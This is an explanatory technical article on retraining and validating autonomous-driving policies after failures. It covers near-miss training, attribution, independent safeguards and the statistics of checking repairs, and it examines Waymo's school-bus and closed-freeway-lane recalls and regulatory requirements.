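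Most simulated driving is uneventful, so a policy learns little per hour from a reward for avoiding crashes. A 2026 study in *Nature Communications*, summarised in University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), trained a driving algorithm on crashes and near misses. Near misses were about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing, and they show manoeuvres that avoided a crash. In tests at Mcity, the university's test site, the vehicle's safety performance improved by 90%. The university's summary doesn't include the underlying crash rates or the number of test drives, so the improvement is hard to compare with other results.

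*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a version of dense reinforcement learning that trains simulated traffic for testing cars. It builds on *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, earlier work by Feng, Sun and colleagues from the same group. The method starts each drive in a critical situation, removes the uncritical moments, joins the remaining ones, and passes the reward back along the shortened sequence. If only 20 of the 1,000 steps before a crash are critical, the reward from the crash reaches the first critical step through 20 links instead of 1,000.

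To see what this does to the gradient, let $p$ be the share of moments that are dangerous, $G_d$ their average gradient and $G_o$ the average gradient of ordinary moments. Ordinary training follows

$$G=p\,G_d+(1-p)\,G_o$$

Dropping the ordinary moments leaves only $G_d$. If $G_o$ is zero, as Liu and Feng assume, the direction stays the same and the estimate is less noisy. Otherwise the direction changes, and the policy may lose skills that training on ordinary moments was maintaining.

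A safer version samples dangerous moments more often and reweights the gradients to compensate. If dangerous moments make up a share $q$ of each batch, training multiplies their gradients by $p/q$ and those of ordinary moments by $(1-p)/(1-q)$, which keeps the average gradient at $G$. With $p=0.001$ and $q=0.5$, a batch of 1,000 contains about 500 dangerous moments instead of about one. Their contribution to the variance falls by a factor of 500, while that of ordinary moments roughly doubles.

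The correction makes the gradient more precise but doesn't make rare situations count for more. Omitting the correction makes them count for more, which the engineer may want, but this changes the objective in the same way as raising the weights of rare clips.

Near misses also supply the contrast that reinforcement learning needs. Many methods compare each drive's reward with the average. If ten drives all hit the fence and score −1, they all equal the average, and none of the actions looks better than another. If three of them instead stop just short and score +1, the average is −0.4. The three stops are then 1.4 above average and the seven crashes 0.6 below it, so training can favour the actions that led to the stops. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also trains the surrounding cars to produce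 near misses that suit the policy's current ability.

The simulated near misses have to resemble real ones. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* shows that this is possible for at least one roundabout. Its simulated traffic crashed at a rate of $1.25\times10^{-4}$ per kilometre, compared with $1.21\times10^{-4}$ for the real traffic there.

Henry Liu, who directs Mcity and co-wrote the work on the curse of rarity, describes a "seesaw problem" in which training on one failure leads to another. For example, a policy trained on hundreds of simulated fences might start braking for open gates. Keeping ordinary driving in every batch reduces this risk, and so does including situations that resemble the failure but in which the car should keep going.

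### Attribution when no clip contains the action

If a policy was trained by imitation, an engineer can search its training data for clips in which a driver behaved similarly. DriveRL took its starting scenes and goals from recordings, but it learned its actions by trial and error rather than by copying drivers, so if it drives into a fence, there may be no recording of a driver doing the same.

The question of what in training caused the action still has an answer, but training now has more parts that the engineer can change:

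$$\Delta=\mathbb E\big[b(A(D',R',M'),s)\big]-\mathbb E\big[b(A(D,R,M),s)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of starting scenes and goals, $R$ is the reward, and $M$ is the simulator, including how other road users behave. The engineer can see the effect of one of them by changing it and retraining the policy, for example by removing the arrival bonus, adding closed streets, or making collisions with fences end the drive.

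Influence scores are harder to interpret in reinforcement learning. The standard formula assumes that the other examples stay the same when one example gains weight, but removing one starting scene changes the policy at the next update, and therefore the actions it tries and all its later experience. A score calculated from stored drives can estimate the effect on the next update, but it may be a poor guide to the effect on the final policy. Retraining gives a better estimate but takes a lot of computation. One DriveRL run takes about 2,000 processor-hours, so six runs of each of two versions would take about 24,000.

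DriveRL makes diagnosis easier because its critic, a network that predicts future reward, makes a separate prediction for each reward term. The engineer can compare these predictions for two actions at the fence. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Reward term | Drive on | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Safety penalty | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Arrival bonus | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Driving quality | +0.1 | +0.2 |
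| Total | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Driving on scores higher only because of the arrival bonus. The predicted safety penalty also looks too small, perhaps because fences were rare in the critic's training data. Both explanations are hypotheses to test by retraining, since the critic's predictions can be wrong and the policy doesn't always choose the action the critic scores highest.

Tracing an action in DriveZero takes two steps. The camera policy learned by imitation, so influence scores can identify the frames whose teacher paths contributed to the action. The engineer then has to explain why the teacher chose those paths, which is possible only if each training example has a record of its original scene, its goal, the teacher's version and the reward settings. Synthetic clips need the same kind of record, with the expert and the renderer in place of the teacher and the reward.

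### Fixed rules and second planners as a safeguard

Any retraining can change behaviour in unexpected places, so there is a good case for a safeguard that training can't alter. A simple rule could reject every path that crosses a detected obstacle and brake instead. Engineers can test the rule separately, and it behaves the same way after every policy update. Waymo's onboard checks follow this principle. *Transformer-based human-motion forecasting coupled with safe reinforcement learning for telepresence robot co-navigation* keeps a robot's safety filter outside the learning process for this reason. *Explainable AI analysis of brake control in CARLA* cites reviews that call for constraints or filters because reinforcement learning can otherwise try unsafe actions.

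The rule's main limit is that it depends on detecting the fence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy fails at 10% of fences and the rule at 5%. If the failures were independent, both would fail at 0.5% of fences. But if both rely on a detector that misses 4% of fences, and their other failures are independent, both fail at about 4.1%, roughly eight times as often. A safeguard with its own sensor, such as lidar, is therefore more useful than a second rule that uses the same list of objects.

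False alarms are the other drawback. If a street is closed in one of 100,000 clips and the rule brakes wrongly in one of 10,000, it causes ten unnecessary stops for every necessary one. Making the rule less sensitive reduces these stops but makes it miss more real obstacles.

A second planner can find a way around an obstacle instead of only braking, but rule-based planners also struggle in unusual situations, where the car would most need a backup. When other traffic replayed its recorded movements, PDM-Closed scored 92.84 on nuPlan's standard test set and only 65.08 on the hard set, even though it receives the true positions of objects. DriveRL fell much less, from 95.16 to 89.97.

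DriveRL can also simulate up to 64 possible next actions for five steps and switch to one that looks clearly better than its first choice. This check raised its score on the same hard set by 1.16 points. But the check isn't an independent safeguard, because it uses the same policy and critic and could give the same wrong result for the fence.

A safeguard that works well also hides the policy's failures, because the car stops at the fence whether or not the policy's planned path did. Engineers should log the original path every time the safeguard overrides it. These logs show how often the policy still fails, and each override records a situation that the policy's own driving led to, which an expert can label in the next round of DAgger.

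## Checking that a repair worked, in tests and on the road

After retraining on the new clips, the policy stops at the fence. This result covers only one scene and one trained network, so the engineer moves on to harder checks: unseen examples of the same type of failure, scenes that look similar but need a different action, the full regression suite, retraining with several random seeds, and finally monitored driving. Any safeguard should be off during the simulated checks so that it can't hide a failed repair.

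### The original scene and unseen closures

The cheapest check repeats the drives that reproduced the failure, with the same traffic settings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old policy hit the fence in 18 of 20 drives and the new one in none. The policy has clearly improved, but it may still fail sometimes. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent clean drives is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

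$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05=2.996$. For 20 clean drives the exact bound is 14%, so the car might still hit the fence as often as one time in seven.

The policy can also pass this check by memorising the street, because the engineer has worked on it for weeks and may have put edited versions of it in the new training set. Unseen closures are a better test, provided the engineer set them aside before starting the repair and split the data by street. Splitting by clip would put the same street in both the training and the test set. The unseen scenes should vary everything that the description of the failure class leaves open, such as the type of barrier, the light and the approach speed. The earlier results for TransFuser++ showed how much the type of barrier can matter.

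Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If one failure occurs, it takes about 4,700 encounters, and if two occur, about 6,300.

These figures assume independent encounters, and simulated drives often aren't. Suppose the engineer runs 75 drives in each of 40 streets. If the outcomes within a street have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of encounters is

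$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of drives per street. With $\rho=0.5$, the 3,000 drives are worth about 79 independent ones, and the upper bound is 3.8% instead of 0.1%. More streets would help far more than more drives in the same streets. The bound also applies only to the mix of scenes in the test. If most of the 40 streets have large, well-lit barriers, it says little about thin fences at night.

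### Scenes that need another action, and the regression suite

A policy that stops for everything would pass every test described so far. The engineer therefore also needs scenes that resemble a closed street but where the car should keep going, such as a half-closed street, an open gate, a fence along the pavement, or a street that workers have just reopened.

It is best to decide before the test how many extra stops are acceptable, because half-closed streets are much more common than closed ones. If they are 100 times as common, and the repair raises the share at which the car wrongly stops from 3% to 12%, the car makes nine more unnecessary stops for every closed street it meets. Stopping is less dangerous than driving into a fence, but nine stops in moving traffic carry some risk of a rear-end collision.

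The regression suite is a large, fixed collection of scenes that covers ordinary driving and every failure the company has already repaired. Each scene has its own pass criterion, and each new version of the policy must drive all of them. Because the old and new policies drive the same scenes, the engineer can ignore those where both pass or both fail and compare the rest. Suppose that out of 5,000 scenes, the new policy passes 40 that the old one failed and fails 25 that the old one passed. If the two policies were equally good, each of these 65 scenes would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of 25 or fewer new failures would be about 4%, so the result is moderate evidence of a net improvement.

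Someone still has to look at the 25 scenes. The removal tests in Policy-Aware Data Valuation showed that an average can rise while hundreds of scenes get much worse. Rerunning them several times with both policies separates lasting failures from scenes that were always close to failing. A new collision that recurs in the reruns should block the release, regardless of the average.

Large suites also produce false alarms. If the engineer sorts the scenes into 200 categories and tests each for a decline at the 5% level, about ten will fail by chance. Retesting the flagged categories on fresh scenes will show which declines are real. If engineers keep adjusting the training set over months until the policy passes, they fit the policy to the suite, and passes become less reliable. They can slow this by keeping part of the suite sealed until the final test before release.

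### Several seeds, one released policy

Retraining with several seeds tests whether the new clips reliably produce a policy that stops. If two of six runs still drive at the fence, the clips have not solved the problem, and the failure may return at the next routine retraining. Even if all six runs stop, up to 39% of further runs could still fail, by the exact formula above.

The company puts only one of these networks on the road, and good results from the other five don't prove that the repair worked in that one. The engineer has to run the full set of tests on the exact version that will drive. If the engineer chose that version because it had the best results of the six, some of its lead is luck, so it needs another test on scenes that weren't used to choose it.

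### Monitored driving

A staged release limits the damage if the repair fails. The new policy can first run in shadow mode, planning paths while the old software drives, then drive with a safety driver on board, and then drive a small part of the fleet. Shadow mode is an open-loop test on real roads, so it can reveal a planned path that runs through a fence, but not how the car would recover after braking late.

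The company should log every closed street its cars meet, including those where nothing goes wrong. Otherwise it can count failures but can't calculate a failure rate. Reaching 3,000 clean encounters on the road can take a long time. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). If a fleet of that size met one closed street per 50,000 miles, an invented rate, it would need 75 weeks to meet 3,000. By then the company would have replaced the policy several times, and strictly speaking, each new version restarts the count.

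Showing that failures have become less frequent takes fewer encounters. In an invented comparison, the fleet has 10 failures before a repair and 5 in the same number of encounters afterwards. If the repair had no effect, each of the 15 failures would be equally likely to fall in either period, and the chance of five or fewer in the later one would be

$$P=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{15}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{15}=\frac{4944}{32768}\approx 0.15$$

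So halving the failures from 10 to 5 is weak evidence here, with a one-sided p-value of 0.15. A fall from 20 to 10 would give 0.049. The number of encounters also matters. If the cars met twice as many closed streets after the repair as before, the same fall from 10 failures to 5 would give 0.009. If they met half as many, the failure rate would be unchanged.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's attempts to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses are an example of these problems on real roads. US drivers must usually stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm.

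Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The system already had a feature that keeps it from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After this change, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

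This is a regression in the strict sense, because a change to one part of the system made an older feature behave incorrectly. To catch it, a test suite would have needed scenes with stopped buses and waits long enough for the car's decision to change. Waymo doesn't report whether its suite had such scenes, or whether the change in prediction came from new training data, a new network or new code.

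Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. NHTSA opened its evaluation on 17 October, after a news report about a Waymo car that had driven around the front of a stopped bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour that month. On 30 October its safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and the company installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

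In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers complained that five of the 19 violations had come after Waymo assured them in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. They demanded that Waymo stop driving during school transport hours. Waymo declined, according to *The Waymo School Bus Problem* by the autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Koopman. But if the 19 violations had all happened by 14 November, the five came while Waymo was still rolling out the fix, and some of those cars may not have had it yet. The five violations are therefore only weak evidence against the completed fix, though they do give good reason to doubt the assurance of 5 November.

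Waymo responded publicly on 5 December, saying it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Five days later it filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles, which had already received the remedy. Waymo reported no collisions and linked 12 citations to the defect, all from between 25 September and 14 November, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations are not among them. Some of these may have had another cause, which the remedy would not necessarily fix.

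In early December the district also lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars, and the session lasted four hours, the district's transport director told School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). An official in the district's police department told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the apparent goal was to make the cars better at recognising the buses. In January, Waymo told The Independent (*Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*) that it had used the session to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions" and was reviewing what it had learned. It also said it had seen "material improvement" since the software update.

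The session took place after Waymo had finished installing the November remedy, so the new data can't have contributed to that remedy. The transport director said two or three more violations followed. One was probably the one on 19 December, when a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). No public record shows that any car was running software trained on the new data by then, so these violations don't show that the data were useless.

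The incident of 12 January 2026 has the most detailed public account. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the federal accident investigators, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a five-lane street. It then sent the company's remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

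In this case the car first responded correctly, but a person then gave it the wrong answer. It is not clear that retraining the planner would have helped, although if the car had recognised the bus's signals better, it might not have needed to ask. Triage therefore has to cover remote staff as well as the network. The investigators have not yet determined a probable cause and are also examining other incidents, including one on 14 January.

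On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which investigates whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It wrote that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, and that it would look for the causes. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

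### What the school-bus counts can support

The district counted 24 violations by 14 January, five of them in the two months after 14 November. The rate fell from about 1.5 a week to about 0.6. The earlier test, adjusted for the unequal periods of 12.5 and 8.5 weeks, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.04. But the later period includes the winter holidays. If school buses didn't run for three of those weeks, the later rate is 0.9 a week and the p-value rises to 0.21. On the other hand, Koopman cites a television report that Waymo had just expanded its service area in Austin. If its cars were meeting more buses on each school day, the counts understate the improvement.

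NHTSA's "majority" is even harder to interpret, because its notice gives no total. The August release came 89 days before the remedy was complete, and the query opened 354 days after. If incidents had occurred at a constant rate from the August release, about 80% would have come after the remedy. A share of 51% would mean the daily rate had fallen by about three-quarters, while a share of 95% would mean it had risen almost fivefold. School holidays, the size of the fleet and any incidents from before August would change these figures.

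Waymo's reply about citations may be the most encouraging evidence. At Austin's original rate, there would have been about 30 violations in that city alone during the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. If the district was still issuing citations in the same way, chance can't explain a drop to zero. However, Waymo could have achieved the drop through later software, new instructions for remote staff or routes that avoid buses, so it doesn't show that the November remedy was sufficient. The lack of citations also doesn't rule out violations, since the first event that Waymo linked to the defect, which it found through its own monitoring on 22 September, led to no citation.

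The comparison with human drivers has the same gap. The district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, but far more human drivers than Waymo cars meet Austin's buses. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. Without exact numbers of encounters in Austin before and after the remedy, nobody outside the company can turn the violations into a failure rate. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, NHTSA asked for the number of stopped buses each vehicle had met. Neither the recall filing nor the notice of the query gives that number.

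The public record also doesn't show whether the data from the seven buses ever entered training, or which component failed in the later incidents. The fault could plausibly lie in the rule about blocking priority vehicles, the recognition of flashing lights or the remote staff, and each would need a different repair. Training on clips of buses with unusual lights would not help a car that recognises the bus and still decides it is in the way.

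### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's 2026 recalls over closed freeway lanes are closer to the fence example. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction.

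Those seven cars behaved much like a policy that steers through a gap in a fence. Waymo says the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, which leaves open whether the planner or perception was at fault. The measures Waymo took in April didn't prevent the May events, which suggests that it had defined the failure class too narrowly.

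Waymo stopped freeway driving again and resumed it from 25 June. By 29 June all its driverless vehicles had new software. In November, California barred the company from the state's freeways. According to the Machine Record, a register of incidents based on press reports, the state's motor vehicle department found that three Waymo cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. The register doesn't date these events, so some may have happened before the June remedy. Within days of the ban, Waymo filed another recall for closed lanes, for which it was still developing a remedy, and one for intersections where people direct traffic.

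| Action | Date | Vehicles | Origin of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-bus recall | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Waymo's filing |
| First closed-lane recall | June 2026 | 3,871 | Waymo's filing |
| Query into the school-bus remedy | 6 November 2026 | 2,895 | Reuters |
| Second closed-lane recall | November 2026 | 3,871 | One press report |

Waymo gave the same count of 3,871 in its original filing of 17 June and the amended one of 2 July. The identical number for November could be correct, or a reporter could have copied it from the earlier recall. These counts measure how many cars carry the software, and Waymo put the share with the defect at 100% in both filings. The first closed-lane recall lists 13 events for 3,871 vehicles.

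### What regulators and standards ask for

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and generally need no approval before they change the software. Federal recall rules do require them to describe the remedy, as NHTSA reminded Waymo in another recall, over flooded roads, when the remedy was still in development. But the description can be very brief. In the school-bus filing, the only evidence Waymo gives that the fix worked before release is the phrase "following successful validation". Waymo doesn't state how many tests it ran or what the results were.

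NHTSA can demand much more once it investigates. In its request of 3 December, it asks for every relevant test, including the measures used and their values, and for every relevant design change since March 2020, with the date, the reason and the software versions before and after. It also asks for the causes of each incident. Failing to answer can lead to fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA defines the system as including data on or off the vehicle, so a changed training set would probably count as a design change. But none of the 12 questions is specifically about what the system was trained on.

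In countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to record the purpose of each software update, the functions it may affect, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation. It has no specific rules on training data. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets quality requirements for the training data of high-risk systems but largely leaves cars to vehicle-approval law.

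Industry standards address data in more detail. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and calls for developers to derive dataset requirements from the system's safety requirements and check the datasets against them. UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, which the developer must keep up to date as the system changes. Both standards are voluntary unless a regulator or contract makes them binding.

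A useful safety case for the fence repair would identify the clips the engineer added, the datasets before and after, and the exact policy that resulted. It would also give the number of closed streets the cars met with each version, because it is very hard to reconstruct later if nobody logged the uneventful encounters.
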